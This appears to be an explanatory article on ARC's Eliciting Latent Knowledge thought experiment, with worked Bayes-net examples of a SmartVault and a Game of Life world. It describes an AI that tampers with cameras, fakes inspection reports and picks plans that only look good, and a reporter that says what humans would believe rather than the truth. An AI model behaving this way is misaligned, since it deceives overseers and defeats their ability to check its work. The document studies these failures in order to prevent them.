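# The Bayes-net model of honest and human-simulating reporters

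## Predictors, reporters and Bayes nets

The Bayes-net model of honest and human-simulating reporters is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It describes an AI system that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show, together with a reporter, an added component that developers train to answer questions about what is really happening. For simplicity, the model assumes that the AI and a human both reason about the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Both nets contain what the human can see, such as the video, but their hidden variables differ. Under this assumption, one can write down what an honest answer would be, and also describe a reporter that answers every training question correctly but later gives wrong answers.

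Christiano, Cotra and Xu presented the model in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in December 2021 as the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. The problem named in the title is how to train an AI system to report facts that no camera shows but that its forecasts may depend on. When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

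### The SmartVault

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so an AI system does. The main piece of that system is the predictor, which takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the outcomes in the forecast videos are good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video scores well. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions themselves.

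The weakness of this search is that it selects for good-looking video, so a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal scores no better than one that leaves a convincing fake there or doctors the camera feed. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are sensible but do not want to rely on them, because a clever enough plan might defeat any number of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to be in the position of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending a person in to check has the same problem, because that person is another sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

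The same failure also gives some reason for hope, because the information people need exists inside the predictor. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that a doctored camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. It could hardly do this over a long and complicated sequence of actions without computing somewhere that the camera no longer shows the room. The reporter's job is to extract that information by reading the predictor's internal state and answering questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

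Training a reporter requires questions with known answers. In the baseline that Christiano and colleagues use, these come from easy situations, where a weak AI runs the vault, its plans are simple enough for a person to follow on video, and any tampering it attempts is blatant. People label what happened, and developers train the reporter on those labels, hoping that it will also answer truthfully about plans no person can follow. It plausibly could, because the predictor already models the situation, and translating that into human terms may be the most natural way to answer. But every label records what a person concluded from watching, so the reporter could learn to reproduce those conclusions instead.

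### Two earlier versions of the worry

Christiano and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with essentially the same counterexample, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. In that example, the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To produce training labels, one person places objects in front of a webcam and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Each button press is the end of a causal chain in which the strawberry sits on the pedestal, she sees it, she classifies it, and she presses the button. A sufficiently capable AI can fit the labels with the concept "strawberry", but it can also fit them with "whatever gets the button pressed", which includes a plastic strawberry. If she once accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, only the second concept explains that label.

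Paul Christiano's earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, moved the problem to question answering. His system watches several days of video and answers questions like "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" The "intended model," as he called it, translates between its picture of the world and ordinary language. The "instrumental model" predicts what the people who write the training answers would put down. If someone blackmails Alice and those people never notice, the intended model's answers can reveal it, but the instrumental model's will not. Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental model. It fits the data even where people make mistakes, and it may be simpler, since a good model of the world already includes a model of people that it can reuse. He illustrated the second reason with made-up numbers: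 a trillion bits for the world model, plus 10,000 for the intended way of answering or 1,000 for the instrumental way. He expected few of the post's specific proposals to hold up.

Yudkowsky's argument relies on labelling mistakes. In the ARC report, Christiano and colleagues assume there are none, partly because they see many plausible ways to reduce the error rate and partly because the problem looks hard enough without mistakes. Their argument also no longer requires the AI to have a model of people for some other purpose. Christiano dropped this requirement in a follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, where the human and the AI each have a world model with its own possible states and probabilities, and the two models share only the observations. He did not think human cognition really works this way, but he wanted a case that existing techniques could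 not handle. The ARC report draws the two world models as Bayes nets.

### What a Bayes net is

A burglar alarm can illustrate how Bayes nets work. The example has three yes-or-no variables: whether there was a break-in (B), whether the wiring has a fault (F), and whether the alarm rings (A). Either a break-in or a fault can set off the alarm, so one arrow runs from B to A and another from F to A. No arrow joins B and F, because in this example neither affects the other. The arrows in a Bayes net may never form a loop.

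Each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. Nothing points to B or F, so their tables hold one number each, say a 10% chance of a break-in on a given night and a 20% chance of a fault. The table for A has four numbers, one for each combination of B and F. In this example, the alarm rings with probability 0.01 if there is neither a break-in nor a fault, 0.5 with only a fault, 0.9 with only a break-in and 0.95 with both.

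The probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product of the matching table entries:

P(B, F, A) = P(B) × P(F) × P(A | B, F)

The vertical bar means "given". The same rule holds for a net of any size: the probability of a combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given the variables that point to it. This requires storing far fewer numbers than a table with a probability for every combination. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, but if no variable has more than three arrows coming in, the tables need at most 80 entries.

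The alarm is an observation, a variable whose value someone can see. The break-in and the fault are latent variables, which we have to infer. If the alarm rings, we condition on that observation by keeping only the states in which it rings and dividing the probability of each by their total probability, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probabilities of the latent variables given the observations.

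| Break-in | Fault | Before the alarm | Chance of ringing | Product | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.0072 | 0.04 |
| no | yes | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.48 |
| yes | no | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.0720 | 0.38 |
| yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0190 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.1882, and the last column is each product divided by that total. The two rows with a break-in add up to 0.48 in that column, so the alarm has raised the probability of a break-in from 10% to 48%. It has also raised the probability of a fault from 20% to 58%.

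Hearing the alarm also makes the state of the wiring evidence about burglars. Before the alarm rang, the chance of a break-in was 10% with or without a fault. Now, if an electrician finds a fault, the probability of a break-in drops from 48% to 0.019 / (0.090 + 0.019), or about 17%, because the fault already accounts for the alarm. Statisticians call this explaining away. If she finds the wiring sound, the probability rises to 0.072 / (0.0072 + 0.072), or about 91%. The two independent causes have become negatively correlated (the correlation coefficient here is about −0.73) only because someone observed their common effect, and nothing in the vault connects the wiring to the burglar.

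A posterior depends on the net as well as on the evidence. A second observer knows that burglars in this town usually damage the wiring on their way in, so her net has an extra arrow from B to F. It gives a fault a 90% chance when there is a break-in and about 12% otherwise, which leaves the overall chance of a fault at 20%. After hearing the same alarm and the same report from the electrician, she puts the probability of a break-in at about 61%, while the first observer put it at 17%. Both calculated correctly, and applying the first net more carefully would not reveal the missing arrow.

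Anyone can list all the cases for three variables, but each further yes-or-no variable doubles the list. In a large net, working forwards from causes to effects is still easy. You draw a value for each variable that has no incoming arrows, then follow the arrows down. Working backwards from effects to causes can take an enormous amount of computation, because it means finding what best explains the evidence. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a predictor that lists every possible world and computes the probability of each, though they note that some approximate method would be more realistic.

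### Two nets for one vault

In the SmartVault, the predictor's net has three observations: the action sequence, the first part of the video (before the vault acts) and the second part (after it has acted). Everything else in the net is latent. A latent variable may be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a particular wire. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the action sequence and the first part of the video, computes the posterior over all remaining variables, and outputs its probabilities for the second part.

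This makes precise the claim that the predictor "knows" about a theft. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, then the values of some variables in its posterior must represent the tampering. That information may be spread over thousands of variables that correspond to no human word, rather than held in one labelled "tampering". The literature calls this difference between the variables the predictor and the human use to describe the world an ontology mismatch.

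The human has her own Bayes net. When she labels training examples, she sees the action sequence and both parts of the video, so she conditions on all three to infer her latent variables, including where the diamond is. To answer a question, she looks up the relevant variables. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume all humans share one net. She has an advantage over the predictor because she sees the outcome it has to forecast. But in the cases that matter she is worse off, because her net may lack the variables that would distinguish a real diamond on screen from a staged one. Like the observer without the extra arrow, she then can't tell them apart by watching more closely.

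The reporter has access to the predictor's posterior and must answer questions about the variables in the human's net. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce, the direct translator and the human simulator. The rest of their argument is largely about how to get the first and avoid the second.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues agree that real neural networks are not tidy Bayes nets, but they think the model is informative because of how they do research, which they describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as the baseline of labelling easy situations. The breaker responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the human might work inside. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that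 it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more details and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that the strategy would have found the good reporter after all. If the breaker's story holds up, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise, the breaker needs a new story.

One surviving story is enough to reject a strategy because the builder is claiming that the strategy works for every possible predictor. In *My research methodology*, which the ARC report cites for the approach, Christiano writes that he wants training methods for which no one can tell a plausible story ending in severe misalignment, whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. So the breaker does not have to argue that predictors will be Bayes nets, or even that they are likely to be, only that one could be. Such a predictor is neither contradictory nor physically impossible,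 and reasoning of this kind seems a plausible way to handle at least some parts of the world. The Bayes net is a test case rather than a claim about how actual AI systems compute, though ARC expects messier systems to pose the same difficulty along with others.

The standard is severe, and one can fairly object that the game rules out a strategy that fails for one imaginable predictor, even though it might work for every predictor anyone ever builds. Christiano and colleagues accept this for two reasons. They fear that a strategy that works for systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to replace it. Working on paper is also fast, so they can examine many strategies in the time it would take to implement one. But this method gives no estimate of how often a strategy would fail in practice.

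The breaker also has to show that the bad answer is plainly wrong about something concrete that the human understands, and that there are good grounds for saying the system had the right answer available. Both conditions are met if the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because it forecasts a swap for a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still there. The bad reporter must also be one that training could realistically produce. Christiano and colleagues rule out a reporter that answers truthfully in every year except 2022, when it replies "banana" to everything, because they expect ordinary regularization (penalties during training that favour simpler or otherwise preferable solutions) to prevent anything so arbitrary. The human simulator is harder to rule out because the labels it has to match came from a human.

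## A vault with one camera: the two reporters defined and compared

The direct translator and the human simulator both use the predictor's posterior to get a probability for some variable in the human's net, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. They differ in which part of the posterior they use.

### The direct translator

The direct translator has a translation function for each variable in the human's net, which computes that variable's value from the values of some of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a human variable for the diamond's location, with possible values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The translation function goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which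 of the human's options covers that point, and sets the human variable to that option. If the diamond is very far away, the result is "out of the country".

The predictor is usually unsure which state the world is in, so the translator applies the function to every possible state and adds up the probabilities. Write x for a complete state of the predictor's net, e for the evidence the predictor has received, and f for the translation function of a human variable H. Then the translator's probability that H has the value h is

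P_translator(H = h) = Σ P_AI(x | e), summed over the states x for which f(x) = h

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considers having the reporter answer directly from the predictor's variables, but assumes that translating them into the human's variables first is the simplest way to answer arbitrary questions. Words like "tree" and "diamond" have a meaning in the human's model but may have none in the AI's. Once the translator has filled in the human's variables, it answers from whichever ones the person would have used. This assumes that a suitable function exists for every human variable, which is doubtful for some concepts but easy to accept for the location of a diamond.

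### The human simulator

The human simulator ignores everything in the posterior except the observations. It passes the action sequence, the first part of the video and the predicted second part to the human's net, runs the human's inference on them, and answers from the result. The predictor often gives some probability to several different videos, and in that case the simulator works out the human's posterior for each one and averages them, weighting each by how likely the predictor thinks it is. With o for a complete set of observations,

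P_simulator(H = h) = Σ P_AI(o | e) × P_H(H = h | o), summed over all o

The first factor comes from the predictor and the second from the human's net. The predictor's estimate of where the diamond is enters the formula only through its effect on the video. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of a contest for new training strategies, describes the human simulator as a map that translates the observations correctly and then fills in the rest as a person would. So the simulator makes no mistakes about anything a person can see. It needs only the person's net and a procedure for inference, not a model of her moods or habits.

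Christiano's post compares the two reporters one state at a time. The direct map, which he calls c, takes each state in the AI's model to the matching state in the human's. The indirect map, c*, takes each AI state to the video it would produce, then to every human state that could have produced that video, each with its probability. In his example, one state has a real cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The direct map sends the real cat to "real cat" and the hacked camera to "hacked camera". The indirect map sends both to "real cat", because the video is the same.

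Christiano noticed that if the hack is slightly clumsier, so that a viewer can tell something is wrong, the indirect map sends it to "hacked camera" after all. Two states that differ very little for the AI therefore end up far apart for the human, while the direct map keeps them together. Christiano hoped to train for this continuity but could not make it work, because it is very hard to learn how the AI's states relate to each other without going back through the human's model, which brings the indirect map in again.

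Christiano and colleagues sum up the difference by saying that the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator fills in what she *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions. Here "should" means what she ought to believe if she had the predictor's information, expressed in her own terms. It doesn't imply that she reasons badly, since the simulator may well carry out her inference without error. What she should believe in this sense can also be false, because if the predictor is wrong about where the diamond is, the direct translator passes on the error.

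### The human's net

A vault with a single camera is small enough to work through completely. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The human's net has two latent variables, tampering (T) and the presence of the diamond (D). She thinks tampering has probability 0.01. The diamond is present with probability 0.95 if there is no tampering, but only 0.05 if there is, since people usually tamper with cameras to steal something. The camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if there is tampering, because in her experience the point of tampering is to put a picture of a diamond on the screen. Tampering also causes a visible glitch with probability 0.98, and nothing else causes one.

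We first multiply out the probability of each combination of T and D, then split each probability among the three kinds of video she might see.

| Tampering | Diamond | Probability | Diamond shown, no glitch | Diamond shown, glitch | No diamond shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | present | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 | 0.94050 | 0 | 0 |
| no | gone | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 | 0 | 0 | 0.04950 |
| yes | present | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00049 | 0 |
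| yes | gone | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | 0.00019 | 0.00931 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.94070 | 0.00980 | 0.04950 |

For example, the last entry under "diamond shown, no glitch" is 0.0095 × 0.02, which is the chance that tampering happened, the diamond is gone, and the usual glitch did not appear.

Her posterior for each kind of video comes from its column. If she sees a diamond and no glitch, the probability that the diamond is present is (0.94050 + 0.00001) / 0.94070, or 99.98%. If she sees a diamond and a glitch, she knows there was tampering, and the probability is 0.00049 / 0.00980, or 5%. If she sees no diamond, the probability is zero. When she has to answer yes or no, she says yes if the probability is above one half, so her answers for these three cases are yes, no and no.

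### The same answers in training

The predictor's net is much finer, with variables for the diamond's position, the contents of the camera's memory and much else. The translation function for D returns "present" if the diamond's position is inside the vault. The function for T returns "yes" if the picture on the screen comes from somewhere other than the lens.

During training, a weak AI runs the vault, and three kinds of situation occur. Usually the diamond sits on its pedestal and the camera works. Sometimes a thief takes the diamond after crude tampering that leaves a glitch. Sometimes a thief takes it in plain view, and the camera shows an empty pedestal. Suppose the predictor is certain which of these has happened. The translator gives probabilities of 100%, 0% and 0% that the diamond is present. The simulator gives the probabilities the human would assign, which are 99.98%, 5% and 0%.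 Both answer yes, no and no, which is correct in all three situations.

### A theft without a glitch

Now a stronger AI takes over, and its search finds an action that corrupts the camera's memory. The camera still shows a diamond, with no glitch. The predictor assigns probability 1 to the corruption, 0.96 to the diamond being in a van, and 0.04 to it being on its pedestal.

To answer whether the diamond is present, the direct translator applies its function to both possibilities. The van is outside the vault and the pedestal is inside, so the result is

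0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

The simulator first asks what the camera will show. Wherever the diamond is, the video is the same, a diamond and no glitch, so the average has only one term:

1 × 0.9998 = 0.9998

The translator therefore gives 4% and the simulator 99.98%.

| Situation | Video | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on pedestal, camera working | diamond, no glitch | yes | 100%, yes | 99.98%, yes |
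| Theft behind crude tampering | diamond, glitch | no | 0%, no | 5%, no |
| Theft in plain view | no diamond | no | 0%, no | 0%, no |
| Corrupted memory, diamond probably in a van | diamond, no glitch | not in training | 4%, no | 99.98%, yes |

The simulator is still wrong when asked about the camera instead of the diamond. The translator answers "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" with a certain yes, while the simulator gives yes a probability of 0.0002 / 0.9407, or about 0.02%.

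The human's net includes tampering, even tampering without a glitch, but it has no arrow from this particular action to T. She sees the action, but it looks to her like any other, so she takes a clean picture as strong evidence that nobody touched the camera. Even if she started out thinking that tampering was as likely as not, she would still end up 98% sure that the diamond was present. The total for "diamond shown, no glitch" would be 0.475 + 0.010 = 0.485, of which 0.4755 belongs to states with the diamond present.

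A small change to the example shows what the simulator's answer does respond to. Suppose the corruption has a 10% chance of causing a glitch after all, wherever the diamond is. The simulator now averages over two videos:

0.9 × 0.9998 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905

The human-simulating reporter's answer drops from 99.98% to about 90%, although the diamond is as likely to be in the van as before. The translator's answer stays at 4%.

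This matters because the vault's search procedure picks plans by their scores. Compare the memory attack with an honest plan that has a 90% chance of keeping the diamond safe and a 10% chance of losing it in full view of the camera. The translator gives the honest plan 90% and the attack 4%. The simulator gives the honest plan 0.9 × 0.9998 + 0.1 × 0, also about 90%, but gives the attack 99.98%. If people choose plans by asking the simulator whether the diamond will be there, the search will pick the attack, and asking will be no better than watching the video. Christiano and colleagues also conclude that a human simulator brings back the incentive to tamper with sensors wherever tampering could fool the human.

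The Alignment Research Center asks contestants not to assume that people would eventually notice a theft like this, or that it would resemble the crude ones in the training data. In its test cases, the attack may disconnect the camera and the vault's machinery from the world and put a convincing simulation in their place, so that nothing anyone does afterwards reveals it. The attack also need not resemble detectable tampering in any way a person could recognize. Its early steps may even be useless for detectable tampering, which rules out training on half-finished versions of the attack that people could detect.

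### Why equal answers mean equal loss

Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers match the labels. For N questions the loss is

L = (1/N) × Σ penalty(answer, label), summed over the questions

where the penalty might be 0 for a matching answer and 1 for any other. The reporter enters this formula only through its answers. It makes no difference whether a "yes" came from the diamond's coordinates or from an imitation of someone watching a screen. Take a training set of 10,000 questions, 9,000 from ordinary nights and 500 from each kind of theft. The translator matches all 10,000 labels and has a loss of zero, and so does the simulator. A different penalty for wrong answers would change nothing, because neither reporter gives any. More questions of the same three kinds wouldn't help either.

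*ELK Proposal*, an essay on how to obtain the direct translator, says the simulator gets a perfect score because it exactly reproduces the process that made the labels. The translator also gets a perfect score, but it does so by giving true answers, which match the labels because the human's conclusions in training happen to be true.

Because both reporters get the same loss, the outcome depends on other features of training, such as the network's starting point, its architecture, and the kinds of solution that training tends to find first (its inductive bias). Developers could also add a penalty meant to fall more heavily on the simulator, but it is hard to find one that always does. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, not that it would find the simulator. For a method that is supposed to work in the worst case, that uncertainty is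 already a reason to worry.

The tie depends on grading yes-or-no answers. If developers graded the probabilities instead, the simulator's 5% on the glitchy thefts would lower its score, since the right label is "no" and the translator gives 0%. Christiano discusses a version of this in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The simulator spreads its probability over every state that fits the video, so a score that penalized uncertainty could easily favour the honest answer. But he also describes a third reporter that removes this advantage. It predicts what the human will see and gives whatever probabilities will earn the best score from her on average, so by construction no reporter can score higher. In the vault, it would predict that the human will say "no" after a glitch, and answer 0% instead of 5%. Christiano thinks this reporter is about as simple as the ordinary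 human simulator, though it perhaps takes slightly more computation to run.

### One wrong label in 10,000

So far every label has been correct. Suppose that in one of the 10,000 training questions a thief tampered with the camera and, by luck, left no glitch. The diamond was gone, but the labeller saw a normal picture and wrote "yes". The direct translator answers "no", so it disagrees with one label and has a loss of 1/10,000. The human simulator answers "yes", as the labeller did, and its loss is still zero. Both reporters match the other 9,999 labels, so the direct translator, though honest, now does slightly worse on the only measure training uses.

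The tie between the reporters breaks when the labeller makes what Christiano and colleagues call systematic errors. These follow from the way she reasons, so a copy of her reasoning will repeat them. A slip, such as hitting the wrong key when she meant to write "no", leaves the tie in place because both reporters get that question wrong. She would make systematic errors even with an accurate net and perfect arithmetic. If situations in the vault arose exactly as often as her net assumes, then in 10,000 cases she would say "yes" to a missing diamond about twice (the 0.00019 in the first table) and "no" to a diamond that was still there about five times (the 0.00049). The simulator would match all of these wrong labels, about seven in total. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved related results in a different formal setting,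 where learnable mistakes guarantee a simulator and flawless feedback still permits one.

One of ARC's several replies is to stop asking the reporter to match the human's answers exactly. The developers generate an alternative to each answer, and the reporter receives a loss of 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter is then not penalized for harmless quirks in how people answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the diamond was there, an answer of 10% may not be unambiguously worse than 90%, because unlikely things do happen. They therefore have the reporter answer about one definite state, drawn at random from the predictor's posterior after the predictor has seen the whole video. In any such state the diamond is either there or it isn't, so a wrong answer is unambiguously worse than a right one.

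This handles doubtful labels, but when a theft causes no glitch, the labeller is confident. She is 99.98% sure that the diamond is present, so she will judge the honest "no" to be unambiguously worse than "yes". ARC proposes training a second AI to point out ways in which the human might be mistaken. If it told her that this sequence of actions can overwrite the camera's memory, she might decline to judge, and the example would then penalize neither reporter. She can decline often without harm, as long as enough cases remain in which she is nearly certain. The standard for near certainty is high, since ARC mentions error rates of about one in a billion. With one camera, the labeller falls far short of that even on an ordinary night, because 99.98% leaves about one chance in 5,000 that the diamond is gone. She would need other evidence, such as opening the vault and testing the stone.

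Christiano and colleagues expect raising such caveats to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what will happen and what people will conclude from it. They also admit that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a person doubt anything. They hope that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, will protect against that.

Another reply is to look for the few examples that matter. Labelling a billion questions with extreme care would be very expensive, but if a handful of labels determine which reporter training produces, those labels should stand out. Suppose the developers have kept some situations on which the translator and the simulator disagree, like the corrupted memory, out of the training data. They can then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's answers, to find the examples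 that push the reporter towards the simulator's answer. They can discard those examples or relabel them more carefully. In the 10,000 questions above, the search should find the one theft without a glitch.

A reporter that learned from fewer examples would help too. If 10,000 labels are enough to train it, and the error rate is well below one in 10,000, the labels will probably contain no errors. But some ways of learning from fewer examples could favour the simulator, particularly letting the reporter reuse parts of the predictor, which may already contain a good model of people. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that the hardest cases will need a lot of data, because the honest reporter is itself complicated in those cases.

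All these replies work better if something else already favours the translator. If a training method gave it an advantage of 0.0003 in loss, it would still have the lower loss with two bad labels in 10,000, since each adds 0.0001 to its loss. Christiano and colleagues call this a margin of error, and it is one reason they set labelling mistakes aside: nobody can say how clean the data has to be without knowing how large the margin is. Without such an advantage, the margin is zero and the two reporters tie even when every label is correct.

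### Labels from someone who knows more

Finding a labeller who can recognize a memory attack rules out some simulators, but not all of them. Suppose an engineer knows about the fault, so her net has the missing arrow from the action to tampering, and she labels some thefts of this kind "no". The simulator built on the first observer's net answers "yes" to all of them and its loss goes up, while the translator gets them right. But a reporter that passes the observations to the engineer's net will match all her labels and tie with the translator again. It fails when the vault's AI exploits something the engineer doesn't know either, such as an obscure effect in the camera's transistors. Christiano and colleagues consider several such changes to the labelling, including one in which a human operator plans the tampering herself and then labels the result. She might know that she used the ninth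 of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, whereas an observer might check three others and find nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's habits gives wrong answers here, but one that does the best inference it can in the human net will consider all hundred flaws and find the ninth. It misses the tampering only if the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. If AI assistants teach people more, the labels will reflect the best understanding people can reach with that help, but a reporter can run its inference in a net that contains exactly that understanding and still lacks something the predictor knows.

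## The Game of Life: a world of cells described as objects

The vault example doesn't include a full list of the predictor's variables, or the functions that translate them. Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot say in general what translation functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both correspond to reality in some way, so a translation can go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. But to test a training strategy, they only need cases where the right translation is obvious. They construct one in an appendix to the ARC report, in a world simple enough that they can write both reporters as short programs.

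That world is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, that changes in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and three rules decide what happens to it:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

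These rules involve no randomness, so the starting grid determines everything that follows. Some groups of cells behave like objects. The best known is the glider, five live cells that reappear after four steps in the same arrangement, one cell further along a diagonal. Life enthusiasts call any pattern that travels like this a spaceship. Alignment researchers have often used Life as a test world, and Alex Altair's *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022) lists six examples from the preceding four years.

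Life can be written as a Bayes net with one variable for each cell at each step. After the first step, every variable has nine incoming arrows, from the same cell and its eight neighbours one step earlier. Its probability table covers 512 combinations, and every probability is 0 or 1. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid over 1,000 steps has a billion variables, but all those after the first step share one table. Christiano and colleagues cite Life as a concrete case of a predictor whose net is huge but has a very short description. They add that a realistic predictor would also need probabilities for the starting state, which would be complicated because they would have to include all of its information about people.

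### Cells and counts

In the appendix, the predictor has learned the rules of Life. Its internal state is a set of probabilities over histories, where a history gives the state of every cell at every step. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 square, rather than individual cells. From the way these counts change, they have learned to recognize objects, much as we take a round, red, shiny patch to be an apple. A glider shows up as a difference of five that moves across the counts. When they can't identify something, they call it Active if it keeps changing and Stable if it doesn't.

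| Type | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks randomly | two objects collide |
| Stable | varies | still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers between those sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
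| D | 5 | moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

The speeds appear to be in cells per four steps. In one of ARC's sample questions, a D moves from (4, 10) at step 30 to (5, 11) by step 34, as a glider would. The percentages reflect the humans' ignorance. An Active region obeys the same fixed rules as everything else, but the humans treat its behaviour as random because a count doesn't tell them which cells are alive.

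### The programs

The predictor starts with a probability for every history that obeys the rules. It discards the histories whose counts conflict with those observed so far and rescales the probabilities of the rest. To forecast, it draws one of the remaining histories at random and uses its later counts as the forecast.

Humans infer in the same way, but their histories consist of objects. One history might have two Ds colliding at step 40 and the resulting Active region decaying to an A at step 52. The humans initially assign a low probability to any history in which objects behave differently from the patterns listed in the table. The published pseudocode starts this procedure from the predictor's probabilities, apparently by mistake, since the appendix defines separate initial probabilities for the humans and never uses them.

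Every question has the form "What is the probability that a given location contains a given object at a given time?" The direct translator, which the appendix calls the intended translator, looks up the object's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of the predictor's surviving histories that have this pattern at that place and time. The human simulator takes only the counts from each surviving history, runs human inference on them, and averages the answers, weighted by the predictor's probabilities, as it did with the videos in the vault.

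The lookup works for types A to E, but Active and Stable have no single pattern. One of ARC's sample questions is whether a cell is Active at step 58, and a translator that only matches patterns couldn't answer it. For Stable, a function could check whether a group of cells stays the same from one step to the next and isn't an A, but Active would take more thought. Even a D needs a short list of patterns, since a glider goes through four arrangements before it repeats and can travel in four directions.

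### A block and a tub

Exactly two patterns of four live cells stay still in Life, the block and the tub:

```
Block        Tub

O O          . O .
O O          O . O
             . O .
```

Each live cell in the block has three live neighbours, so it survives. The dead cells around the block each touch at most two live cells, so they stay dead. In the tub, each live cell touches two others and survives. The dead centre has four live neighbours, one too many for it to become alive, and no other dead cell has more than two. Neither pattern ever changes, so each always adds four to the count.

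The humans know the block as type A. They have no name for the tub, which to them is a Stable object that happens to have four cells. Suppose, for illustration, that one Stable object in 20 has four cells. When an Active region settles into something still with a count of four, the humans compare two explanations. On any given step, the region had a probability of 0.05 of becoming an A, and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of becoming a Stable object with four cells. The probability that they are looking at an A is therefore

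0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) = 0.91

Suppose the earlier counts are enough for the predictor to work out what the collision left behind, and every surviving history has a tub at this place. When asked whether there is an A, the translator finds no block in any of these histories and answers 0%. The simulator takes the count of four from each history, runs human inference, and answers 91%. If the predictor instead put 80% of its probability on tubs and 20% on blocks, the translator would answer 20%. The simulator would still answer 91%, because both patterns give the same counts.

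The two reporters agree only when the predictor can do no better than the humans. If the percentages in the table are right, about 1,000 out of 1,100 such remnants are blocks and 100 are tubs, and a predictor with no further information would also answer 91% every time. With a well-informed predictor, the translator answers 100% for the blocks and 0% for the tubs. The simulator still answers 91% for all of them, which is correct on average but badly wrong for each tub. The rarer tubs are, the higher the probability it wrongly gives them. If only one Stable object in 20,000 had four cells, the simulator would give a 99.99% probability that a tub is an A.

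Deleting one live cell affects the two patterns differently, in ways the humans could eventually see. If you delete one from a block, the empty corner has three live neighbours, so it fills in at the next step and the block is whole again. If you delete one from a tub, two of the other three die at the next step and the centre comes alive, leaving two cells that die one step later. A predictor that correctly forecasts one of these outcomes must have represented which pattern is there.

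This example involves no deception, and the simulator fails only because counts don't distinguish a tub from a block. A search for plans that produce type A objects would add the problem from the vault example, because the simulator would score a plan that makes tubs as highly as one that makes blocks. If the training data included tubs, labellers who called every four-cell remnant an A would be wrong about one in 11, and those errors would also favour the simulator, as the wrong label did in the vault example.

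### Larger and larger patterns

Christiano and colleagues also use Life to compare the two reporters, first by length of description and then by computation. They assume that most parts of the programs add little to either, including reading the counts off a history and checking whether a history contains a given object. The comparison of length is then between the translator's list of patterns and the humans' rules for how objects behave.

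Suppose the objects become larger but the humans still describe them in the same way. A D might now be a spaceship of five million cells. The humans' entry for it would still list its size and its diagonal movement at speed 1. Only the number for the size would get longer, from one digit to seven. A translator that lists the pattern cell by cell would need about a million times as much space as before. Christiano and colleagues argue that, in general, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the simulator's grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator could be the longer program, and a training penalty on length would then favour the simulator.

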